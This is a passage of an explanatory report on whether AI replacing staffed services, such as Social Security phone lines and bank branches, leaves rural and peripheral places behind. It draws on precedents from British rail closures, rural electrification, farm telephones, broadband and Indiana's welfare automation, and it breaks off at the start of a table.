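# Will AI services leave rural and peripheral places behind? Evidence from past transitions and from AI so far

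## What does it mean for AI to replace a service, and why does place matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human language or judgement, such as answering a question over the phone, reading a form or drafting a letter. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices now use it to serve the public. Staff such as clerks or nurses may be the only people who use the software, or it may be all that the public deals with. The effect on people depends a good deal on where they live. A city resident who dislikes the new system can usually try another branch across town, while someone in a sparsely populated area may have had only one office to begin with, or none.

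### Assisting, filling gaps and replacing

AI changes a service least when it assists staff. Officials who reply to the public through *Services publics +*, a French programme for improving public services, now search their documents with an AI tool, but people still get their answer from an official. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a study by three French state inspectorates for the Prime Minister's Office, reports that the average reply time fell from 19 days to three and that users were more satisfied.

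Gap filling means that AI provides a service where no staffed version was available in practice. The last two words matter. The town of Plaisir, west of Paris, did have people answering its phones, but they missed 55% of the calls. With AI agents on the line the share fell to 8%, according to Cunéo and colleagues. Callers who used to hear the phone ring out now reach something. (The figure counts calls picked up, which is a lower bar than problems solved.)

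Service replacement means that AI does work a person used to do for the user, and the operator cuts or closes the staffed version. AI introduced to help staff can put their jobs at risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia brought in a chatbot, a program that talks with customers, to take simple requests so that staff could spend their time on complicated ones, ITPro reported. The bank then announced 45 job cuts in customer service because the chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It later reversed the cuts.

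A tool that helps staff can end up replacing them, because managers can use the time it saves for harder cases or to cut spending. Public agencies mostly describe the first use. The University at Albany's *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* summarises a study of government chatbots, which agencies used mainly for routine questions, freeing staff for cases that need a person. The effect on total workload was unclear, since some agencies had fewer calls and emails while at others demand shifted between channels. A finance ministry under pressure may still budget for savings.

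New Zealand's government linked job cuts to AI in one speech. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced 8,700 fewer public service jobs by mid-2029, about 14% of the total, along with three years of budget cuts for most agencies, and told them to adopt AI faster, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Doctors and teachers were exempt. Willis's example of good AI, according to The Spinoff's *Nicola Willis cuts jobs, loves AI, hates NZ First* (2026), was a "scribe" used in hospital emergency departments. That tool assists people whose jobs are safe, and Willis named no comparable tool for the work of the people whose jobs will be cut.

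The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits and runs some 1,200 local "field offices", offers a more detailed record. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, covers its telephone service. A new phone system included a chatbot with answers to 74 common questions, and the calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. The staff available for the national line fell by 13% between October 2024 and June 2025, to just over 4,000. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and on those days they do not serve visitors to their own offices. The average wait, by the agency's measure, dropped from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Callers got through faster, partly with the help of field office staff,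 but the auditors did not examine how this affected service at the offices.

The agency's planning documents for the 2026 fiscal year also set a target of no more than 15 million field office visits, down from over 31 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025). A spokesperson said that the offices would always remain the agency's front line. In March 2025 officials had already rejected press reports of closures, writing in the Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record about Social Security Office Closings* (2025) that they had not permanently closed any local field office since the start of the year. Both statements can be true even as the number of clerks at the counters falls. This can happen without anyone deciding to replace clerks with software, if staff numbers fall, software takes over part of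 the work, and managers move the remaining staff to wherever the queue is most visible.

A list of the jobs AI can do is not enough to determine any of this. Economists use *AI exposure* to mean the share of a job's tasks, or of a place's jobs, that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job loss. Cunéo and colleagues estimate that between 13% and 20% of French public sector jobs are "significantly exposed", but warn that this does not establish how large the productivity gains will be. Budgets have a large influence on whether an exposed clerk gets a better tool or loses their job.

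### Who gains and who loses

For users, the most obvious group, much depends on whether there is a human fallback, meaning a guaranteed way to reach a person when an automated service fails or when they refuse it. KFF Health News describes how John McGing called Social Security on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The chatbot kept giving stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. McGing reached an agent only when the bot seemed to break down. He was a former Social Security employee, and a caller without that background might have had more trouble.

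Replacing a service also affects its workers and the local economy. A benefits clerk or bank teller in a small town spends wages there, and people who come in to see them may shop on the same trip. When software does the work instead, the money that paid those wages goes to the software supplier and is seldom spent in the same town.

AI also affects people who live near its infrastructure. It runs in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers that need land and a great deal of electricity, and developers often look for both outside the big cities. Neighbours may get construction work and tax revenue, but also noise, new power lines and pressure on the local grid. They may not use the services that the data centre runs, and a county can gain a data centre in the same year that it loses its benefits office.

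### What counts as rural, remote or peripheral

Official definitions of "rural" are based mostly on density. According to the US Census Bureau's *Urban and Rural* page, the agency first draws the boundaries of densely built-up urban areas and counts everything else as rural. Under the 2010 rules a settlement of 2,500 people could be urban, but the Bureau raised the minimum after the 2020 census, so some small towns were reclassified as rural without having changed. The European Commission uses a grid of population cells and treats a local area as rural if at least half of its people live outside urban clusters, which are groups of adjoining cells with at least 300 people per square kilometre and 5,000 people in all.

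The USDA Economic Research Service's *Frontier and Remote Area Codes* classify areas of the United States by driving time to towns of different sizes, on the reasoning that larger towns have more specialised services, which people need less often and will travel further for. At the broadest of the four levels, an area is "frontier and remote" if it is an hour or more from any urban area of at least 50,000 people. In 2020, 12.8 million Americans, or 3.9% of the population, lived in such areas, where services such as advanced medical procedures are hard to reach. The strictest level covers only countryside that is also at least 15 minutes from a town of 5,000 to 10,000 people, with longer minimum times for towns of 10,000 to 50,000. The 3.6 million people in these areas have to travel some distance even for groceries and basic health care.

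The two kinds of definition can classify the same place differently. A market town of 8,000 people, two hours from anywhere bigger, is urban on the census map but frontier and remote on three of the four levels that the USDA Economic Research Service uses. An operator might close the town's offices because it is small and far from larger towns, yet a study that compared only "urban" with "rural" would put it in the wrong group.

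That is a reason to prefer the wider term *peripheral place*, which means a place far from large cities in distance or in economic links. It covers small towns and weak regions as well as countryside. Italy's national strategy for its "inner areas" selects them solely by distance from centres that deliver certain services, as Pezzi and Urso (2016) note in *Peripheral areas*. *Inner peripheries in Europe* (2017), a brief from ESPON, the EU's programme for regional research, takes a broader view and describes regions that do worse than their neighbours on development and access to services. Some of these regions are geographically central, and the ESPON project on the subject traces their trouble to weak connections with networks and centres of power. A former mining district half an hour from a prosperous city can be peripheral in this sense.

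### Why the small office goes first

A staffed office costs more per user where it has fewer users, because rent, heating and the minimum staff needed to open hardly change with the number of people served. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates in *Access and cost of education and health services* that a primary pupil in a sparsely populated rural area of Europe costs 20% more per year than one in a city, and over 40% more in Estonia, Finland and Latvia. The OECD's *Rural service delivery* explains that longer transport and the difficulty of attracting and keeping professionals such as doctors and teachers also raise costs.

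The *break-even point* of a staffed local service is the number of users it needs to cover its fixed costs. Suppose an office costs 200,000 a year to run and earns 20 from each visit, so it needs 10,000 visits a year to break even. One such office is in a city and another is in a town. An AI service then becomes available as an alternative to both, and city users adopt it at twice the rate of town users.

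| Invented figures | City office | Town office |
|---|---|---|
| Visits needed to break even | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Visits before AI | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of users who move to AI | 40% | 20% |
| Visits left | 24,000 | 9,600 |
| Yearly result afterwards | 280,000 surplus | 8,000 loss |
| Outcome | Stays open | Closes |

The city office stays open after losing 16,000 visits, while the town office closes after losing 2,400, even though its users were slower to switch. The town office could lose only one in six of its visits and stay open, whereas the city office could lose three in four. The town users who never switched lose the most. They made the remaining 9,600 visits, and they must now travel to the city or use a system they had already chosen not to use. The townspeople who did switch keep the service they chose, and probably didn't know that their choice would help close the office.

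Now add a village so far from both offices that its people never used either. They had nothing to lose, and a service that works over the phone can only help them. (If they had been driving to the town office, they would lose it too, with a longer drive than anyone to the next one.)

Even on these numbers, the town office need not close. If one operator runs both offices, the city surplus would cover the town's loss thirty-five times over. This is a *cross-subsidy*, in which profit from users who are cheap to serve pays for serving expensive ones. An operator may provide it out of habit or to protect its reputation, but will be tempted to stop if it is free to, and the city surplus has shrunk from 600,000. Governments sometimes remove the choice with a *universal service obligation*, a legal duty to serve everyone in a territory on set terms, even where doing so loses money.

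They can also check a system's effects before adopting it. A ministry that checked only total visits would see no problem, because the two offices together keep 33,600 and need only 20,000. *Rural proofing*, which means checking a policy or system for its effects on rural places before adopting it, would reveal the closure. Whether the townspeople would then accept the outcome is a separate question of *legitimacy*, which means that those affected accept that a decision or system was properly made and has a right to be followed. Here no one made a decision about the town until the losses had appeared.

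Public offices rarely earn money per visit, but they too have a minimum size. An office with three staff may be unable to open if it loses one, while an office with thirty can lose three and open as usual. In a July letter to the Social Security commissioner (Office of U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), four senators who oppose the agency's staff cuts cite press reports that closures for lack of staff mostly hit small rural offices, "so small that any understaffing forces them to temporarily shut down." The senators acknowledge that some offices closed for maintenance and that such closures also happened under earlier presidents of both parties. But in late July the agency's own website listed offices in Alabama, Michigan, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that were offering no in-person service.

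The harm from closing an office depends on how far people must then travel. The same letter cites an estimate by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, that losing the nearest field office would double the average person's drive. That is a nuisance for someone who lives ten minutes away, but it can put an office out of reach for someone who already drives an hour. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel* reports that over 6 million older Americans do not drive, and that in some states at least 40% of older people already face a round trip of an hour or more. The operator's accounts include none of this travel, which is part of why closing an office looks like a saving.

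### The comparison case

Whether an AI service is good for a place depends on what its users would have had without it, which may be a good human service, a poor one, or none. This is the *comparison case*, and the same software can be better than one comparison case and worse than another.

Whether a new Social Security service is an improvement depends on what it replaces. In Alaska, some 15,000 residents a year need a replacement Social Security card, and they often travel long distances at high cost to get one, according to an agency release published as Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). For them, the online requests that the agency promised in October 2026 are almost entirely a gain. For a pensioner in West Virginia whose local office has stopped seeing visitors, the comparison is with a clerk who was there until recently.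 Many callers to the national line get no help. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that about 25 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year ended without service, and even a mediocre chatbot is better than an unanswered phone. The chatbot's quality is hard to judge, because the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who spoke to an employee.

The comparison case can also change, partly because of the AI service itself. While the town office is open, the AI service is compared with the clerk. Once the office has closed, partly because of the AI service, the obvious comparison is with no service, so a replacement starts to look like it is filling a gap. Using the office as it stood before the software arrived avoids this problem but can overstate the loss, because many small towns were already losing people and the office might have closed within a few years anyway. Judging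 what AI did to such a town therefore requires an estimate of how long the office would have lasted without it.

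## What happened to remote places when railways, electricity, telephones and broadband came or went?

When people in Britain lost their branch railways in the 1960s, they argued about how long a local service would have lasted without its modern rival. Economists have since made considerable progress on that question. For railways, electricity and telephones, decades of census records show what happened to the places affected. Broadband is more recent, but most AI services depend on it.

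Changes in these networks have tended to affect remote places in one of three ways. A new network may arrive late. People may pay more for it or get a poorer version. Or so many users may switch to something new that the operator withdraws the old service, even from people for whom the new one is a bad substitute. There are exceptions. In 1920, American farms were more likely than other American homes to have a telephone, and many farmers had put up the wires themselves.

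### Britain's rail closures

Between 1950 and 1980 Britain's nationalised railway closed 42% of its track, about 13,000 of 31,000 km, and nearly 60% of its stations. By the early 1960s it was losing over £100 million a year. Travellers were moving to the roads, some reinvestment had failed, and Victorian speculators had built more lines than the country needed. In 1963 the railway's chairman, Richard Beeching, published a report listing stations to close, and people still call the cuts the "Beeching axe". Critics blame the cuts for emptying small towns, though defenders say those towns were already losing people.

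The defenders of the closures have a point, because the fifth of parishes that lost the least rail access were mostly in big cities and were growing faster than the rest well before 1950. Anyone who simply compared places that kept their trains with places that lost them would blame the closures for a decline that had started earlier. Gibbons, Heblich and Pinchbeck (2024) set out to separate the effect of the closures from that earlier decline in *The spatial impacts of a massive rail disinvestment program*, and their 2018 working paper of the same title gives the steps in detail.

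They first scored the rail access of some 13,350 parishes. For each of a parish's three nearest stations, they added 1 ÷ √(road time × train time) for every station that people could reach from there by train, where road time is the trip to the nearby station and train time is the journey onward. Closer destinations therefore counted for more, and a parish's score fell when its own station closed or when a line closed further along. They held speeds at 1950s levels, so only changes to the network could change the score.

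Next they ranked the parishes by how their populations had changed before 1951 and compared each parish with the one next to it in the ranking. The two parishes in each pair had been growing or shrinking at almost the same pace, so the earlier trend cannot explain a later gap between them. A parish that lost 10% of its rail access had about 3% fewer people in 1981 than if it had kept pace with unaffected parishes. The estimate barely changed when they compared only parishes within the same 20-kilometre square.

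Comparing places with similar histories cannot rule out that something else harmed the places that lost railways at the same time. Motorways are the obvious candidate, since the first one opened in 1958. But motorway gains and rail losses were almost unrelated across parishes, and controlling for motorways did not change the estimate.

The 474 stations that Beeching's report listed but that stayed open provide a harder test of whether closures caused the decline. If the list had only picked out declining places, the parishes around these stations should have fallen behind as far as those that lost theirs. They did fall behind, but by under a quarter as much when Gibbons and colleagues looked at whether a parish lost its nearest station, and by just over half as much when they used the change in distance to a station. So part of the decline probably reflects the kind of place and not the closure,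 but it is hard to say how much because the surviving stations were not typical. Many were in very remote areas with few roads, were in constituencies that the governing party held narrowly, or had strong local campaigns behind them, and some lost trains.

Other evidence suggests that 3% may be too low. The planners wanted to keep the trunk routes, most of which run north to south towards London, so east-west lines were more likely to close for reasons that had little to do with the villages beside them. Estimates based on line direction are close to the main estimate, while those based on distance from the trunk routes are about three times as high, though with a wide margin of error.

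Over thirty years, the population of the fifth of places least exposed to the cuts grew by about 25%. The most exposed fifth grew 24 percentage points less, and most of those places had roughly the same population at the end as at the start.

Gibbons and colleagues found that the cuts also reduced the number of local jobs and the shares of skilled workers and young people. In a district where the cuts were one standard deviation deeper than average, the number of men with higher education grew 4% less than average and the number of men over retirement age grew 3% more, holding total population constant. A town can therefore keep most of its population and still lose many of the people it would need to attract new employers.

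People did not move back to places that had lost rail access once cars became common. The population gap was as large in 1991 and 2001 as in 1981, and places that had lost 10% of their access fell another 0.6% behind after 1991. Parishes that lost their nearest station grew 13 percentage points less than others, about half the advantage that parishes had gained when stations first opened there in the 1830s. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much a place's growth depends on keeping the service that produced it.

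The distance to the nearest station mattered much more than cuts elsewhere on the network. The same may be true of benefits offices and bank branches, where closures also mainly change the distance to the nearest open counter. A good substitute reduced the harm, but few of the places that needed one got it. Where motorways did little for a parish, losing rail access reduced its population by about twice as much as the average estimate implies. In a summary for general readers, Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the motorways would have done little for the worst-hit places, because the roads did not go where the railways had been. They estimate that London's commuting area would have had 9% fewer people in 2001 without the closures.

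The closures did much less harm to the country as a whole, lowering productivity by perhaps 1.8% according to the working paper's rough calculation. The railway chose lines to close mainly because they lost money, although some loss-making lines survived because remote areas with few roads needed them.

### How electricity reached American farms

American farms waited about half a century for electricity. In 1930, 85% of non-farm homes had it, compared with fewer than 10% of farms, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). Power companies were put off by the cost per user. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in the country, according to a 1925 trade magazine. When the industry's association built lines to 359 families as a trial, it lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

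Some farmers got power earlier by paying for it themselves. MinnPost's *Power to the farmer* (2017) recounts how 26 farms in Yellow Medicine County, Minnesota, formed a co-operative in 1914 and bought all the equipment, including the poles, which city customers did not have to buy.

Most farms got electricity after 1935, when the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for power lines. According to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013), the agency lent for 25 years at 2.69% to 3%, when similar loans cost about 6%. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, or just over three customers per mile, the same density that the industry had considered hopeless.

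Cheap credit was one reason these lines could now pay. The agency's designs also doubled the distance between poles and did away with bulky hardware, which cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. Ownership mattered too, because 90% of the money went to co-operatives that belonged to their customers and did not need to make a profit. Most private utilities did not apply, because they expected the agency's limits on electricity prices to make the projects unprofitable. Some companies sent people to farmers' meetings to suggest that members would be liable if the co-operative failed, although a member risked only a $5 joining fee.

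The agency also did much of the work that a small rural group would have struggled with. Its staff wrote a model state law for electric co-operatives, checked engineering plans, and trained managers and bookkeepers. By 1940 its loans had connected over 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity. The low interest rates amounted to a subsidy worth 18% to 26% of the loans when the agency made them, yet borrowers repaid almost everything, and in 1960 fewer than 1% of the loans were more than 30 days behind. Most of these lines needed a patient lender, but did not need a continuing subsidy or a legal duty to serve the farms.

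Even this programme first reached the places that were easier to serve. The agency wanted its money back, so it favoured projects close to the existing grid and turned down groups that could not buy wholesale power cheaply enough.

Farm electricity was worth more than it cost, even though the companies had been right that supplying it would be unprofitable for them. Lewis and Severnini estimated its value from changes in land prices, house prices and wages as the grid came closer. They found that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its yearly income to be connected, and that the benefits exceeded the cost of the line even with fewer than four farms to a mile. They attributed about 60% of the gain to better homes, with electric light and pumped water, and the rest to more productive farming.

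Lewis and Severnini also studied the long-run effects of waiting longer for electricity. Utilities placed large power plants to suit cities and construction costs, and rural customers used less than 10% of the output, so it was largely luck whether a rural county got a new plant nearby early or late. Among counties whose distance to a plant fell sharply between 1930 and 1960, they compared those where most of the drop came before 1940 with those where it came later. In 2000, forty years after practically every farm had been connected, the early counties had 15% more people than similar late ones. The extra jobs were mainly in construction, services and trade.

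This is good evidence that a delay of ten or twenty years can have lasting effects. It is weaker evidence that electricity created growth for the country as a whole, since some of the extra people in the early counties might otherwise have lived in the late ones. In counties near cities, the gain came partly from suburbs, which pushed up property prices and crowded out farming. Farm employment and land values rose in the first decades, but the total population of these counties hardly changed. Kitchens and Fishback likewise found that in the 1930s the loans raised crop output but did little for the rest of the local economy. Most of the programme's effect on where people live came after 1940.

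### The farm telephone, and how farmers lost it

At first the telephone also mostly served cities. In 1895, after 18 years of monopoly by the Bell company, the 62% of Americans who lived in rural areas had 3% of the telephones (Mueller, 1994, *Universal Service in Telephone History*). Villages should have been cheap to serve per user, because operators still connected calls by hand and a large exchange was more complex and expensive to run than a small one. But Bell had chosen to build a long-distance network for businesses in the larger cities.

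Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and rivals moved into the places Bell had ignored. Around 1900, Iowa farmers began organising their own telephone systems and stringing lines from one farmhouse to the next, according to Iowa PBS. By 1907 commercial rivals had set up 10,109 exchanges, and farmers and other rural groups had built 17,702 small systems. In a December 1902 article reproduced by the State Historical Society of Iowa, a newspaper writer called the farmer's telephone a leading cure for the isolation that drove young men off the land.

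By 1920, 38.7% of farms had a telephone, compared with 30% of all households. Mueller attributes this to Bell and its rivals refusing to connect their networks. A shopkeeper who wanted to take calls from farmers had to join whichever network the farmers used, so each company had reason to sign up as many people in as many places as it could, even at a loss. Bell opened about 4,500 exchanges in smaller towns in these years.

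Nora Lewis (2026), in *Early Last-Mile Telephones*, gives farmers less of the credit, writing that no major farmers' movement pushed for the telephone. Both accounts can be right, since farmers could string wires to neighboring farms without a campaign. The American case was unusual. In Bavaria, according to Ploeckl, the telephone was at first mainly an amenity for people in cities and reached more rural places over time. Europe had 0.7 telephones per 100 people in 1912, against 8.8 in the United States. Mueller points out that few European countries outside Scandinavia had independent competitors.

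Farmers often got worse telephone service than people in cities. A home-made line in Indiana might connect one house to just one other, according to Indiana Public Media's *Tin Cans Strung Across The Cornfield* (2013). Companies put up to ten subscribers on one shared line, and Bell gave some villages a public telephone instead of an exchange. Customers of one network could not call customers of the other. Arrival on worse terms is the hardest of the three patterns to measure, because the farm census recorded whether a house had a telephone but not how good the service was.

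A million fewer farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920, and at least a third of the farm homes that once had one gave it up, according to the sociologist Claude Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987). Census figures in USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States* show that the decline was uneven.

| Share of farms with a telephone (%) | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
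| United States | 38.7 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 38.2 | 65.0 |
| Iowa | 86.1 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 81.9 | 91.7 |
| The South | 19.8 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 16.1 | 45.3 |

The national share of farms with telephones was already falling in the 1920s, so the Great Depression explains only part of the decline. In the South, where farm telephones had always been rarer, the share fell by almost a third between 1920 and 1930. Nora Lewis describes rural lines built before the First World War that were falling apart by the 1930s, and mentions high costs as a possible reason farmers gave up the service. Building their own lines had connected farmers early, but those lines had no city customers to help pay for new poles or newer equipment.

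By 1950 over 90% of these farms had electricity, but the share with a telephone was slightly lower than in 1920. Farmers may have valued electricity more, but the two networks also differed in their access to credit. Electric co-operatives had been able to borrow from the federal government since 1935, while telephone co-operatives had not. Congress extended the loans to rural telephones in 1949, at 2% interest, according to North Dakota Studies' *Telephone*. Bell opposed the bill because it worried that the loans would strengthen small companies and co-operatives. The share of farms with a telephone rose from 38% to 65% within a decade, and by the 1990s rural households were about as likely as urban ones to have one.

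Many people credit the regulated Bell monopoly with this result, because profits from long-distance calls helped to pay for local lines. But Mueller found no sign that regulators deliberately used those profits to make household service cheaper until around 1970, when about 85% of homes already had a telephone. On his account, the cross-subsidy did little to bring telephones to the countryside, though it may have helped to keep them affordable there. The cross-subsidy was also easy to lose. After the courts and regulators broke up the monopoly in the 1980s, the US Congress's technology office warned in *Rural America and the Changing Communication Infrastructure* that the old ways of providing access to rural areas were "no longer viable".

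### Broadband, and links that people do not use

Broadband has so far mainly arrived late in remote places. In 2025, 85% of the world's urban population and 58% of its rural population used the internet, according to *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ratio of the urban share to the rural share has fallen from 1.6 to 1.5 in four years. At that pace, the world would need about 16 more years to reach 1.1, Europe's current ratio.

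Africa's ratio of urban to rural internet use is 2.6. In low-income countries as a group, only 14% of rural people are online, so six in seven cannot use an AI service that runs over the internet. In high-income countries, where 94% of people are online, the gap has almost closed, partly because the urban share cannot exceed 100% and rural areas catch up once nearly everyone in cities is online. The ratio also counts anyone who uses the internet at all, so it does not distinguish a village with a slow, expensive connection from a suburb with a fast one. Europe's ratio of 1.1 means that the delay in getting rural people online is nearly over there, but it does not show whether their connections are good enough for a video call with a doctor.

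Building the network does not guarantee that people will use it. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda that had been on the electricity grid for up to ten years and found almost half of households still unconnected. Connected households used little electricity, owned few appliances and did not increase their consumption over time, so Masselus concludes that economic gains can hardly justify the investment. Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, summarises similar results from India and Kenya. India's national programme between 2005 and 2014 raised electricity use without much effect on economic growth, and a randomised trial in Kenya found no meaningful economic gains 5 to 15 months after connection.

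Auth replies that the American gains also took decades to appear. That is a fair response to the Kenyan trial, which could only have measured immediate effects. It is less convincing for Rwanda, where ten years of flat consumption give little sign of larger gains to come.

Poverty alone does not explain the difference, because Kitchens and Fishback put incomes in many of the American areas that received loans in the 1930s at about the level of developing countries today. But families need wiring and appliances to benefit from a power line, and American households could borrow for both. The Rural Electrification Administration offered five-year loans for wiring, and other federal programmes financed appliances. Lewis and Severnini attribute part of the large gains to this credit.

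## What happened when online and telephone systems replaced staffed local offices?

Once most people in a place have phone and internet access, a bank or public agency can try to serve them without a local office. The closest precedents for AI come from the United States, where economists have studied bank branches, welfare offices in Indiana and Social Security offices. The banks offered apps, and Indiana offered a website and a call centre staffed by people. Like organisations now turning to AI phone agents, they assumed that customers could manage without someone behind a local counter.

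### Mobile banking and the branches that closed

American banks closed branches for several reasons after the 2008 financial crisis, so a count of closures cannot show how many were due to mobile banking. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Bank competition amid digital disruption*, instead tracked the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for everyday internet use on a phone. Coverage grew from under 4% in 2007 to 86% in 2018, reaching some counties years before others. The researchers compared counties within the same state and year to see whether branches and prices changed more where coverage had grown more. Before 3G became widespread, branch numbers in those counties had changed in much the same way as elsewhere. Their earlier working paper, Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), sets out the method and most of the figures.

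Bank customers changed their habits first. Between 2013 and 2019, the share of Americans who mainly used a branch to reach their bank accounts fell from 30% to 19%, while the share who mainly used a phone rose from 6% to 36%. In 2019, 58% of people under 45 mainly used their phones, compared with 21% of those 45 and over.

Banks then closed branches, some far more than others. Jiang and colleagues ranked banks by how many branches they had per million dollars of deposits in 2007. The quarter of banks with the lowest ratio cut their branches in a county by 4% once 3G fully covered it, while the rest cut hardly any.

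After that, prices moved in opposite directions. Banks that served people by phone could lend in counties where they had no office. More banks did so, and they competed by offering better rates. Banks that kept their branches had fewer rivals for customers who wanted in-person service, and could charge them more. The banks that relied least on branches improved their savings rates by 1.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the central bank's rate, while the others worsened theirs by 1.6. The loss to savers at those other banks was small, about $1.60 a year on savings of $10,000.

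Older people lost more from the disappearance of branches than from the change in rates. Jiang and colleagues modeled how customers choose banks and how banks set prices and branch numbers. They estimated that older savers lost 7 cents for each dollar on deposit, while younger savers gained about one cent. These estimates include the value people place on having a branch nearby, inferred from their choices, so the loss is far larger than what would appear on a bank statement.

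Some people also stopped using banks or went elsewhere for some services. Where 3G fully covered a metropolitan area, people over 45 were 13% more likely to have no bank account or to have used services such as payday lenders and cheque cashers, while people under 45 were 25% less likely. Among people with family incomes below $30,000, the older group was 31% more likely and the younger group 45% less likely.

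In the model, most of the harm to older savers came from lending going digital. Branches serve both savers and borrowers, and business from borrowers, who are younger on average, subsidized the branches that older savers used. When younger borrowers came to value digital services more, branches became less valuable to banks, and older savers lost branches they used. In a simulation where only savings accounts went digital, older savers were no worse off.

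The number of closures 3G caused is much less certain than the order of events. In the direct comparison of counties, 3G was associated with a 1.4% fall in the number of branches, about a sixth of the total decline over the period. But phone companies built 3G first in affluent areas, where demand for branches was also strong, and this could hide part of the effect. To address this, Jiang and colleagues used only the differences in coverage predicted by lightning, which damages network equipment and slows construction. They estimated that full coverage reduced the number of branches by 27.6%.

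The 27.6% estimate is about twenty times as large as the first and needs caution. Counties with a lot of lightning expanded their coverage only about 3.5% more slowly over twelve years than other counties in their state, so the method has to greatly scale up small differences in branches, including any caused by other differences between stormy and calm counties. In support of the method, lightning had no detectable effect on branches between 2001 and 2006, before 3G existed, and the two groups of counties had similar economic trends. The direction of the effect therefore looks sound, but its size is best read as a wide range, from 1.4% to 27.6%.

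#### Who lost their branch

Banks closed more than twice as many branches in counties with many people under 55 as in counties with few. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mobile Banking, a Boon to Many, Disadvantages Those Who Bank at Branches* adds that closures were more common in richer counties. Banks cut back where many customers had switched to mobile banking, in this case younger and more prosperous places. Older people with modest incomes living among younger, richer neighbours were in the worst position, so the losers were not simply rural residents.

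This differs from the British railway closures, which fell hardest on places that were already growing slowly. It also complicates the break-even logic, since a small office may last longer than a big one if its customers are slow to switch. The study doesn't show how remote places fared, because Jiang and colleagues divided counties by age and measured access to banking by metropolitan area.

Digital banking did benefit customers on average. Koont (2023), also studying the United States, found that it increased competition and lowered the average markup on deposits and loans. Most of the gains went to consumers, mainly wealthier ones. This is consistent with branch-reliant banks charging more, since the average markup can fall while customers who depend on branches pay more.

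Customers who switch because their branch has closed may also be harmed in ways that neither study counted. Loh's *Closing bank branches, opening up to scammers* describes research by Gloria Yu, Chishen Wei and Kenny Phua on American branch closures. After a branch closed, about 82% of its visits did not move to another branch, and its customers spent more time on banking and other apps. Unwanted phone calls in the county rose by 23.7% a month. Identity theft complaints from the bank's local customers rose compared with those from customers of other banks in the same county, so a general rise in crime is an unlikely explanation. Yu also argues that tellers had protected people by spotting suspicious transactions.

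Jiang and colleagues simulated two remedies. In the 2022 paper, they simulated a cap on the share of branches that banks could close. Banks raised prices to cover the cost, but older savers were still better off because they valued branches so much, and customers as a whole gained. The later versions propose paying older savers to adopt mobile banking. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2024) concluded that this would offset the harm "at minimal cost", and the 2026 article concluded that it could reduce the disparities cost-effectively.

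The subsidy is attractive because it still lets banks close branches that few people use. But it has been tested only in a simulation, which assumes how older savers respond to money, and money may do little for someone with failing eyesight or no phone signal at home. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that the problem may fade as people who grew up with digital services replace the baby boomers. That may well happen with mobile banking, but those people could find the next system as unfamiliar as their parents found apps.

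### Indiana's welfare offices

Indiana replaced local staff much more abruptly. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels described the state's welfare system as full of errors, fraud and poor service, and the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. People could now apply for benefits online or by phone without having to meet a caseworker.

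Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that a local caseworker used to look after a set of families and guide each through the process. Under the new system, computers put tasks in a queue, and callers reached a different operator each time. The state also had to scan all its records, so people had to resubmit documents they had already handed over on paper.

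Indiana began with smaller places because it expected the largest counties to find the change harder. The system went live in 12 relatively rural counties in October 2007. By May 2008 it covered 59 of the state's 92 counties, which had 48% of its welfare cases. It never reached Indianapolis. The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others.

Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document could lead to a refusal, and refusal letters did not explain what the mistake was. Operators who fell behind sometimes recommended refusals to make their work look more punctual. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her benefits after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she called to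 explain. A deaf applicant waited far longer than she should have because the system required a telephone interview.

The state stopped the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Because the system had reached only part of Indiana, Wu and Meyer could compare enrolment in the automated counties with enrolment in the rest, using records on nearly 3 million people. They left out the two most populous counties, which were too different for a fair comparison. Food aid enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years before the change.

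Enrolment fell in all three programmes that IBM handled: food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, or TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The losses differed a great deal, apparently because the programmes differed in how often people had to prove they still qualified.

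| Automated counties compared with others | Cash aid (TANF) | Food aid (SNAP) | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
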